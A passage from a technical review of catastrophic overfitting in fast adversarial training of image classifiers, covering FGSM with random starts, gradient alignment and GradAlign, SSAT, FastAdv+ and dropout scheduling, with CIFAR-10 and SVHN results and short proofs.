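Random starts did not work with every step size. When the group varied the step size on CIFAR-10 from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy increased with step size up to 10/255, but steps larger than 11/255 gave 0%. The recommended step of 10/255 was therefore the best one they found but very close to the point of failure.

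In every failure, accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this pattern catastrophic overfitting.

In the notes that accompany their code, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2019), in *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, gave a list of causes, which they described as incomplete:

- a step size so large that the adversarial examples cluster near the edge of the budget
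- a random start that covers only part of the budget
- long training with many epochs, and fine-tuning at very small learning rates.

Weeks later, the same three researchers (Rice and colleagues) found that FGSM-RS ran into trouble with longer training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The recommended step of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting, so they had to reduce it to 7/255. The network then showed ordinary robust overfitting instead, and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 46.3% at its best to 40.2% at the end. A cyclic schedule of 50 epochs avoided both problems and reached 46.8%, so the short schedule helped FGSM-RS work as well as making it fast. They noted that the number of epochs had to be chosen carefully, since shorter runs left the network undertrained and longer ones brought robust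 overfitting back.

### Early stopping

The collapse is sudden and shows up on training images, so it is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked a single batch of 128 training images with PGD-5 from one random start. If accuracy on that batch dropped suddenly, they stopped training and kept the network from before the collapse. A CIFAR-10 epoch has about 390 batches, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation.

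Early stopping preserved robust accuracy in runs that would otherwise have ended with none. It gave 38.86% robust accuracy with a zero start and 40.38% with a random start and a step of 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later used the same training set-up and got 36.35% for the zero start over five seeds.

But the networks saved by early stopping were about 6 to 7 points less robust than those trained by FGSM-RS with the recommended step, which never collapsed, and their clean accuracy was about 71%, against 84%. This is probably because stopping cut off the end of the schedule, where the learning rate falls and networks usually improve most. Judging by its training time, the average zero-start run stopped at about epoch 19 of 30, when the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. Early stopping limits the damage from a collapse but doesn't prevent it, and how much robustness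 it preserves depends on how late the collapse happens.

### Two hypotheses

Wong and colleagues drew two conclusions from these experiments, which they presented as hypotheses.

**Training examples must span the whole budget.** With a zero start, FGSM changes each pixel value by +ε or −ε, or by 0 if its gradient is zero. R+FGSM adds two moves of ε/2, so each pixel value changes by −ε, 0 or +ε. Neither method trains the network on changes in between, and the group thought the network learned to be robust only to those few values. A random start with a moderate step fills in the rest of the range. A step of 16/255 pushes every pixel value back to the edge of the budget even with a random start, and that run collapsed too.

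They supported this by using PGD to attack two CIFAR-10 networks, one robust and one collapsed. Against the robust network, most of the perturbations lay near the edge of the budget. Against the collapsed one, more of them lay between the original image and the edge, where the network had seen no training examples. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit any other explanation in which FGSM overshoots the point of highest loss, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

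Some of the paper's results fit this hypothesis less well. Free training had succeeded with perturbations of only −ε, 0 and +ε. The FGSM runs that started from the previous batch's perturbation should also have seen only these values, provided that the first perturbation was zero, and they reached 42.37% robust accuracy. In the MNIST comparison, starting at ±0.15 and taking a step of 0.30 produces perturbations of ±0.15 and ±0.30. This adds values inside the budget, yet those networks did no better than the ones trained with R+FGSM. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion refuted the hypothesis by showing that PGD training loses no robustness when every perturbation is forced to ±ε.

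**Wong and colleagues argued that defenders do not need strong adversaries during training.** They thought a rough approximation of the loss maximum was enough, whereas the standard view, following Mądry's group, was that a network becomes robust only if the training attack comes close to the true maximum. For testing, Wong and colleagues still recommended attacks with many steps and several restarts.

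The results only partly support the claim that a weak attack is enough for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with one step from a random start gave 46% robust accuracy, compared with 51% for seven steps. Single-step training also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and outside that range the model lost all its robustness. Whether a weak attack is enough seems to depend on how well one step approximates the maximum loss throughout training. Later experiments with larger perturbation budgets narrowed the claim further. The group left open when approximate solutions are good enough.

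## Gradient misalignment and the GradAlign regularizer, 2020

The CIFAR-10 results that revived single-step training were for a budget of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, using the same kind of network and 30-epoch schedule, with five random seeds per setting. Plain FGSM training stayed robust up to 6/255. FGSM-RS, with its recommended step of 1.25ε, stayed robust up to 9/255, but at 10/255 its accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 0%. A random start therefore slightly raises the budget at which training collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse.

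The pair then investigated why a random start helps. Their answer led them to a measure called gradient alignment and to GradAlign, a penalty that keeps this measure high during training.

### Training only on the corners of the budget

Under the L-infinity norm, the allowed perturbations form a box with one dimension for every pixel value. FGSM perturbations almost always lie at a corner of this box, where every entry is +ε or −ε. Wong and colleagues had blamed catastrophic overfitting on this lack of variety in the perturbations.

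To test the idea, Andriushchenko and Flammarion altered PGD-10 training so that it moved every perturbation to a corner before updating the weights. They trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| PGD-10 | 50.48 ± 0.20% |
| PGD-10, corners only | 50.64 ± 0.23% |

Both FGSM and the altered PGD trained the network only on corners, but only FGSM collapsed, so diversity cannot be what protects a network. PGD computes its corner using ten gradients, so it usually finds one where the loss is high, whereas FGSM uses a single gradient.

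### Lemma 1: a random start shortens the perturbation

The replacement explanation concerns the length of the perturbation in the ordinary Euclidean sense, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an image with d pixel values, an FGSM perturbation has length ε√d, because every entry is ±ε. FGSM-RS leaves some entries smaller than ε. Lemma 1 of the paper bounds the average length for any step α between 0 and 2ε:

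$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The calculation works on one pixel value at a time. Suppose the gradient is positive, so the attack starts at a random offset between −ε and +ε, adds α and clips at +ε. A fraction α/2ε of the starting offsets end on the edge and contribute ε² each to the average squared change. The remaining offsets end somewhere between α − ε and ε, and averaging their squares gives the rest:

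$$\mathbb{E}\,[\delta_i^2] = \frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} t^2\,dt = -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

By symmetry, a negative gradient gives the same result. Multiplying by d and taking the square root gives the bound, because the average length is at most the square root of the average squared length.

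With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the three terms are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε², which add up to 0.789ε². The square root is 0.888ε, so at a budget of 8/255, the FGSM-RS perturbation is about as long as one that moves every pixel value by 7.1/255. With a step of 2ε, or 16/255, the terms add up to exactly ε² and the shortening disappears. FGSM-RS had collapsed at this step size in the earlier experiments.

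The calculation assumes that the gradient's sign is independent of the starting offset. This is exactly true when the gradient is constant throughout the box, but less accurate once the loss starts to curve, which is when catastrophic overfitting happens.

A shorter perturbation suits FGSM because the attack relies on a straight-line prediction of the loss. Adding the next term of the approximation gives

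$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of the length, so cutting the length by 11% cuts the ignored term by about 21%.

The formula holds only for a smooth loss, and ReLU networks have kinks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error of the linear approximation directly on 512 test images. They took perturbations at the corners of the box and set increasing fractions of the entries to zero, which reduces a perturbation's Euclidean length without changing the size of its largest entry. The error depended heavily on length and was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners.

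### FGSM with a shorter step

If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM-RS, with no random numbers at all. The pair tested this at a budget of 8/255, with early stopping for all three methods:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

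The second and third rows differ by a quarter of a percentage point, which is within the variation between seeds. At this budget, a random start gave no benefit beyond that of a shorter step.

The match does not prove that length causes the collapse. One reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that this part of the paper "looks more like correlations than explanation". Corner-only PGD perturbations are as long as FGSM's and do no harm, so length can matter only through its effect on a one-step attack. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) weakened the account further in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* by pointing to a single-step method that prevented collapse with larger perturbations than FGSM-RS uses.

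With a shorter step, the attack explores only part of the perturbation budget, and the trained network is less robust than one trained with PGD when the test budget is larger than the step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore looked for a way to keep the full step without causing catastrophic overfitting.

### Measuring gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient stays the same throughout the box. Gradient alignment measures how close a network comes to this:

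$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y),\;\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For an image with two pixel values, gradients of (3, 4) at the image and (4, 3) at a nearby point have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and FGSM would take the same step from either point. If the nearby gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and FGSM would move the second pixel in opposite directions from the two points.

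An alignment of 1 is a slightly weaker condition than a linear loss, because the cosine does not depend on the size of the gradient. FGSM does not either, and as with logistic regression, it is exact as long as no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box.

One dimension is enough to show what goes wrong when the gradient does change direction. Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and moving it by d changes the loss by

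$$d - 8d^2$$

with a budget of 0.2. The slope is 1 − 16d, which is 1 at the original image, so FGSM takes a full step to d = 0.2 and expects the loss to rise by 0.2. In fact the loss changes by 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12. The "adversarial" image is easier for the network than the original.

The loss reaches its maximum within the budget at d = 0.0625, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.031 above its starting value. PGD with steps of 0.05 would stay close to this maximum.

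In one dimension, the cosine of two slopes is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The slope is positive below 0.0625, which covers about 65.6% of the range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the gradient alignment is 0.656 − 0.344, or about 0.31. With a budget of 0.05, the slope is positive everywhere in the range, the alignment is 1, and FGSM finds the maximum exactly. FGSM can therefore find the maximum of a loss at a small budget but miss it at a larger one, which fits the finding that catastrophic overfitting begins above a certain budget.

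*SORA* reports that some adversarial examples for trained networks have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, and that these examples become more common when a network collapses.

### Alignment during a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment on test images during the CIFAR-10 run in which FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as the multi-step one. Then, within an epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM roughly doubled.

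An alignment of 0.05 means that the gradient at an image is almost unrelated to the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell in the same way. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had measured low agreement between one-step and iterative attacks on a fully trained ImageNet network. Here the agreement disappeared within a single epoch.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) finds the same pattern with a different measure, the error of the straight-line prediction. This error jumps abruptly when an FGSM-trained network loses its robustness to PGD, but stays negligible throughout training under TRADES, which generates its training examples in several steps.

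### A network with four filters

A ResNet-18 has millions of weights, which makes it hard to see what changed inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained a network with only four convolutional filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at a budget of 10/255. Each filter computes a weighted sum of each 3×3 patch of the image. The results go through ReLU units, and a final layer combines them into class scores. This network also collapsed, around epoch 6, with the same simultaneous drop in PGD accuracy and alignment. Collapse therefore doesn't require a deep network or a very large number of weights.

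The network had only four filters, so the pair could inspect each one. After the collapse, the fourth filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. A textbook version multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and subtracts the pixels above, below, left and right. On a smooth area of any brightness, the result is close to zero. If noise raises the centre by 10/255 and lowers the four neighbours by 10/255, the result changes by 80/255. The output of a filter that averages nine pixels changes by at most 10/255 under noise of the same size. After the collapse, the fourth filter's weights and the weights that carry its output onwards kept growing, unlike those of the other filters, so its noise-sensitive output came to dominate the network.

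To see how this destroys alignment, consider a network with a single filter. Its gradient depends on the ReLU units that are switched on, meaning those with a positive input. If all positions in the image carry equal weight, the alignment at an image simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{units on both with and without noise}}{\sqrt{(\text{units on without noise})\times(\text{units on with noise})}}$$

In the trained network, the Laplace-like filter gave mostly negative values on clean images, so nearly all its units were off. Random noise switched on almost half of them. For example, if 20 of 1,000 units are on for the clean image, 500 are on with noise and 10 are on in both cases, the alignment is 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.10. For a filter with 500 units on in each case and 480 in common, it would be 0.96.

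The pair then set the fourth filter to zero, and the network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This intervention is much stronger evidence than curves that move together, but it shows only that one filter destroyed the alignment. They do not say whether the network regained any robustness to PGD. They also could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

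### Lemma 2: why training starts well

FGSM training always works for a while before it fails. Lemma 2 explains the good start by showing that a network with random weights has high gradient alignment. It covers a network with one convolutional layer, m filters and k non-overlapping patches per image. The filter weights w are independent Gaussian random numbers, the biases are zero, and the values in each patch z are uniformly random between 0 and 1. As k and m grow, the alignment is at least

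$$\max\left\{\,1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\!\left[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|_2,\;z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\right]^{1/2},\;\; 0.5\right\}$$

In the proof, the interactions between different filters average out because there are many independent random weights. The alignment then becomes the share of active units that stay active after the noise is added, with larger filters counting for more. A unit switches off only if the noise lowers its input by more than the unit's original response to the patch. The noise is as likely to raise the input as to lower it, so at most half of the active units can switch off, and the alignment is at least 0.5.

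The other bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to fall from its average. If t is the filter's response to the patch divided by the filter's length, the probability that noise switches the unit off is at most e to the power −t²/(2ε²). At a budget of ε = 8/255, this bound is about 0.6% for t = 0.1, and a typical t under the lemma's assumptions is nearer 0.6. Noise therefore switches off very few units, so the alignment is close to 1.

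The pair also checked the result numerically. For random one-layer networks, the alignment and both bounds stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 for every budget up to 0.1, and an untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85.

The lemma no longer applies once training has changed the weights, because they are no longer independent random numbers. It still helps explain why a Laplace filter is so harmful. The filter's weights add up to zero, so its response to a smooth patch is close to zero, and a little noise can determine whether the unit switches on. Patches of real photographs are often smooth, although the uniformly random patches in the lemma rarely are.

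### GradAlign

GradAlign adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss whenever the gradient changes direction inside the budget:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y),\;\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Training then minimises the loss at the FGSM point plus λ times Ω, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the pair used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255, and interpolated between them for the other budgets. They chose these two values by their results on test images, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The exact value is not critical, however. At 16/255, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, while with much smaller values some or all of the runs collapsed.

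The penalty Ω is slow to compute and differentiate because it depends on two image gradients, each the result of a backward pass. To update the weights, the software must record those backward passes and then differentiate through them, a technique called double backpropagation. On the pair's hardware, FGSM training with GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM training alone. PGD-5 training would take roughly the same time as FGSM with GradAlign, and PGD-10 a little less than twice as long.

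GradAlign cannot replace adversarial training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed FGSM from the loss and kept the penalty, robustness barely improved. A linear classifier has a gradient alignment of 1, the maximum, yet Goodfellow's linear model misclassified almost every FGSM image. High alignment makes the one-step attack accurate, but the network still has to train against it to become robust.

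### Results across budgets

The table gives the pair's main CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five seeds. Robust accuracy is under PGD-50-10.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
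| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At perturbation budgets up to 6/255, all the methods performed almost equally well. At 8/255, GradAlign came within 2.5 points of PGD-10, but PGD-2 was slightly better and, counting passes, needs about half the computation. At 16/255, GradAlign was the only single-step method that retained any robustness. PGD-2 training had also become unreliable at that budget, and adding GradAlign fixed this. PGD-10 training still outperformed FGSM with GradAlign by 4.4 points.

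The gap was wider on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. At 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 42.08% against 52.08% for PGD-10. At 12/255, it reached 24.04% against 38.32%, only a little above the 18.5% that a classifier would score by always predicting the most common class. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent.

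Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried much larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and found no sign of catastrophic overfitting. At 32/255, FGSM with GradAlign had 12.93% robust accuracy but only 23.07% clean accuracy, so the run tests the method's stability and does not produce a useful classifier. At 8/255, training for up to 200 epochs did not cause catastrophic overfitting either, although robustness on test images declined slightly, as in the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described.

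Under AutoAttack, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.58% to 44.54% with GradAlign and from 45.10% to 42.80% with FGSM-RS, a normal drop for networks of this kind. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell from 28.88% to 20.56%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same tendency at both budgets, but GradAlign lost about 29% of its accuracy at 16/255, compared with 6% at 8/255. They gave no AutoAttack figure for PGD-10 training at 16/255, so it is unclear whether GradAlign's gap to multi-step training widens under the stronger test.

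They also compared GradAlign with two older penalties, each added to FGSM training. One penalises the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. The other, CURE, penalises the squared difference between that gradient at the original image and at the FGSM point.

| Penalty added to FGSM training | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
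| CURE | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

All three methods prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE's robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 62.39% against 58.46%.

Reviewers of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper were mostly worried about training time. One thought that GradAlign, which is three times slower than FGSM, should be compared with PGD-3 training. Another preferred early stopping because it is simpler and faster. However, early stopping loses a lot of clean accuracy, while GradAlign's clean accuracy stayed within 2 points of PGD-10's at both perturbation budgets. A third reviewer doubted that a single random point is a good test of linearity in large images, since an attacker looks for the worst point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got similar results with the FGSM point,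 but they tested this on small images.

### Does misalignment start the collapse?

GradAlign keeps gradient alignment high, and the collapse doesn't happen. This is good evidence that the networks in these experiments could not collapse without losing alignment, but it does not show whether alignment is lost before the collapse or what causes the loss. The penalty also restricts the network in other ways, since clean accuracy at 8/255 was 3.3 points lower than with FGSM-RS.

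The timing somewhat supports misalignment as an early step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion described the two drops as concurrent. *SORA* tracks an FGSM run batch by batch and reports that alignment started to fall at about batch 3775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3825. A lead of 50 batches is short, and an earlier change in the network could have caused both.

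*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the average length of the gradient also rises suddenly just as robust accuracy falls, and treats this as a sign that the learning rate is too high. Judging by timing alone, the gradient's length is as plausible a cause of catastrophic overfitting as its direction. The comparison of penalties favours direction, because penalising length gave erratic results at 16/255, whereas GradAlign, which ignores length, was stable.

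Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Its robustness to PGD-10 kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably. Robustness declined later, then recovered while alignment was almost zero. With GradAlign, it did not decline at all. They concluded that high alignment is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary. Their network was much weaker than a ResNet-18 and they tested it on only 1,000 images, so the result may not carry over to the networks people use. It is consistent with how alignment is measured, though, because alignment is an average over random points and a one-step attack can still succeed when that average is low.

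The larger gap in this account is that it does not explain why the loss becomes curved. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. This eigenvalue is the rate at which the slope changes along the most sharply curved direction. Curvature rose steeply early in training under both FGSM and PGD, so a more curved loss seems to be a normal part of learning to be robust. It then levelled off under PGD but jumped under FGSM when the collapse occurred. In the experiment they examined most closely, it ended about 100 times higher under FGSM than under PGD.

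Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the loss of linearity to the observation that, in ordinary training, gradient descent learns simple functions first and more complex ones later. This would explain why catastrophic overfitting starts late, but it also applies to PGD training, which does not collapse at these settings. PGD checks several points within the perturbation budget, so when the loss peaks between the image and the edge of the budget, PGD finds the peak and the weight update reduces it. FGSM training does not check these intermediate points, so the network can reach the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

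## Distorted decision boundaries and early remedies, 2020 to 2021

GradAlign prevents the collapse but does not explain why the loss becomes curved. Other groups studied the same failure in 2020 and 2021, and most proposed a remedy that needs less computation.

### Wrong answers between the image and the FGSM point

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the points between an image and its FGSM example. In one case, a collapsed network correctly classified a photograph of a dog and its FGSM example, but misclassified versions with a smaller amount of the same perturbation. They call this decision boundary distortion, meaning that the boundary between the network's classes has changed so that a region of misclassified images lies partway along the FGSM direction. FGSM's single full-size step passes over this region,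 but PGD can land in it.

To measure distortion, they take the set S of images that the network classifies correctly both without a perturbation and at the full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of S that the network gets wrong somewhere in between:

$$d=\frac{\big|\{x\in S:\ f(x+k\,\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell))\neq y\ \text{ for some } 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S|}$$

They estimated d by testing 100 points along the line for each image. If S contains 800 images and the model misclassifies 600 of them at one or more of those points, d is 0.75.

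In a 200-epoch FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 dropped. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45 and robustness returned. After epoch 72, robustness collapsed again and did not recover. Two multi-step methods, PGD-2 and TRADES, showed no distortion.

Kim and colleagues blamed the fixed size of the perturbation, since single-step training never checks the points in between.

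### Training on the smallest perturbation that works

Their remedy, stable single-step adversarial training or SSAT, checks some of those points:

1. Compute a perturbation δ as in FGSM-RS.
2. Run the network on c evenly spaced points between the image and the full perturbation.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network gets wrong. If it gets them all right, train on the full perturbation, and if it was already wrong at the random start, train on the unaltered image.

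With c = 3, a network that fails at two thirds of δ and at the full δ trains on the two-thirds version.

Early in training the network gets most images wrong, so the average perturbation starts small and grows. To test whether this gradual growth was enough to prevent collapse, Kim and colleagues ran FGSM-RS with the same average size in each epoch, applied equally to every image. Training still collapsed, so choosing the size for each image matters. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also found that, as the step size grew, training collapsed first on images with large gradients.

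Each extra point costs one forward pass and no backward pass. The CIFAR-10 results after 200 epochs were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| SSAT, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 11.1 |

SSAT prevented the collapse with about a fifth more training time than FGSM-RS, but all the robust accuracies are low. The SSAT network correctly classified nearly 100% of its training images under PGD-7 but only a third of the test images under PGD-50-10, so robust overfitting probably lowered the scores. SSAT also trains on weaker perturbations whenever they are enough to fool the network, which favours clean accuracy over robustness. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-100 benchmark, SSAT had 66.79% clean accuracy but only 18.83%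 under AutoAttack.

### The order of events

Measurements taken once per epoch can't show whether distortion comes before the loss of robustness. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, took a plain FGSM run at 8/255 that collapsed at epoch 13, resumed it from epoch 12 and tested it batch by batch, with 196 batches per epoch:

- **Up to batch 140**, the network was robust, and a longer step along the FGSM direction did more damage than a shorter one.
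- **From batch 140 to 392**, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. Accuracy under FGSM rose for short and long steps alike, until step length made almost no difference.
- **From batch 392 to 784**, the gradient grew quickly and a step of 20% of the FGSM length became the most damaging. The distorted boundary appeared in this stage.

In this run, the entire FGSM direction stopped working as an attack before any region of misclassified points appeared along it. Distortion was therefore part of the end state here and cannot have started the collapse. Kim's networks were trained with random starts and might have followed a different order, but the results do not show this.

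### Collapse under one-step DeepFool

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also saw a collapse when they trained with a single-step version of DeepFool. This attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, then moves the image just past that point. In a linear two-class model, every pixel value moves by the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the two-pixel cat classifier described earlier, with a score of 0.3 and weights of 4 and −3, that is 0.3/7, or about 0.043. DeepFool normally repeats the calculation until the classifier's answer changes, but for training they used one step with 2% overshoot.

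At 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower decline than with FGSM training. The DeepFool steps became shorter because the gradient had grown, and a larger gradient makes DeepFool's formula predict a closer boundary. The attack therefore probably stopped too early. No new region of misclassification appeared, and a full step still did more damage than a fraction of one.

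The DeepFool result is evidence against fixed perturbation size as the general cause, because DeepFool chooses a different size for each image. Both attacks rely on a prediction from one gradient, while SSAT checks that prediction by running the network. This agrees with the gradient-alignment account. After the collapse, iterative DeepFool needed more steps to reach the boundary, a sign that the boundary had become less linear.

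Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli then tested whether random starts help by shortening the perturbation. They stretched FGSM-RS perturbations to the full Euclidean length of FGSM ones. At 8/255, training with the stretched perturbations avoided collapse for step sizes up to 0.75ε, so whether a network collapses depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its length. Smaller steps, which leave the perturbation closer to its random start, made training more stable but less effective. The best robust accuracy was 34.05% with a step of 0.25ε and 43.80% with 0.75ε.

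### Recovery from brief collapses

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that FGSM-RS succeeds because it can recover from a sudden loss of robustness. They compared two 30-epoch runs, one that ended robust and one that collapsed around epoch 26, and tested both every 10 batches over the last five epochs. The successful run also lost its robustness suddenly but regained it within a few batches, which tests at the end of each epoch would have missed.

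They concluded that FGSM-RS works because it can recover from collapses. A random start can help the attack find a useful direction again, and training on the resulting examples repairs the network. This recovery seems to fail in longer training. With 25 random seeds and a conventional learning-rate schedule, every FGSM-RS run collapsed by epoch 70.

To test the explanation, they removed the random start and trained with PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and stayed robust. Collapses became much rarer when they added the random start back. The random start therefore helps prevent collapses as well as end them, and recovery only partly explains FGSM-RS's success.

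Their method, FastAdv+, keeps the random start. Every 20 batches, it measures PGD accuracy on a batch of validation images. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 points since the last check, it trains on PGD-10 examples for the next 20 batches. A network tested just after one of these PGD-10 phases had 39.41% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 38.68% under FAB, so it had regained real robustness.

A second version, FastAdvW, uses FastAdv+ at a budget of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs and then switches to PGD at 8/255 for fewer than ten. On CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, the results were:

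| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 46.14% | 12.35 |
| FastAdv+ | 48.43% | 28.32 |
| FastAdvW | 53.09% | 40.73 |
| PGD | 51.74% | 166.45 |

FastAdvW beat full PGD training in a quarter of the time. Part of the gain came from the smaller early budget, which also raised PGD training to 52.14% when Li and colleagues applied it there.

Li and colleagues explain why some collapses end, but they attribute the onset to the gradient masking that Tramèr's group had described. Their results fit the gradient-alignment account, but they did not measure whether alignment returned along with robustness.

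### Early overfitting and dropout

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked the ratio of the loss on FGSM examples to the loss on the clean images. In FGSM training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then fell, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 batches. From then on, the attack was making the images easier for the network. Under PGD training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

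Vivek and Babu also tested the network on FGSM examples made with a separate, ordinarily trained network. The loss on these examples started to rise just as the ratio started to fall. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to its own FGSM examples early in training.

Vivek and Babu's remedy was dropout, a standard treatment for ordinary overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Earlier work had found that dropout did not help, but had used it only after the final, fully connected layers. Vivek and Babu used it after every non-linear layer, starting with a high dropout rate and lowering it steadily to zero. On CIFAR-10, the rate started at 50% and reached zero halfway through training.

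On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under PGD-7 from 0.09% to 45.66%, close to the 47.23% achieved with PGD training. Clean accuracy was 82.01%, compared with 85.70% for PGD training. An epoch took 187 seconds, compared with 159 for FGSM training and 820 for PGD training.

The network stayed robust after dropout had ended, which supports the idea that these runs were most at risk early in training. Vivek and Babu thought that the high learning rate at that stage made overfitting easy. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite for FGSM-RS, which was more likely to overfit late in training, when the learning rate is small. Early overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain every collapse. A loss ratio below 1 is another sign of lost linearity, and it shows that the attack has failed without explaining why. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also noted that Vivek and Babu had tested dropout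 only at small budgets, where the collapse is easiest to avoid.

### The length of a Frank-Wolfe attack

In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) looked for a warning signal that takes little compute and found one in a different multi-step attack, Frank-Wolfe. At each step, this attack computes the corner of the budget that FGSM would choose from the current point and moves part of the way towards it. The result is a weighted average of corners, so it stays within the budget without clipping.

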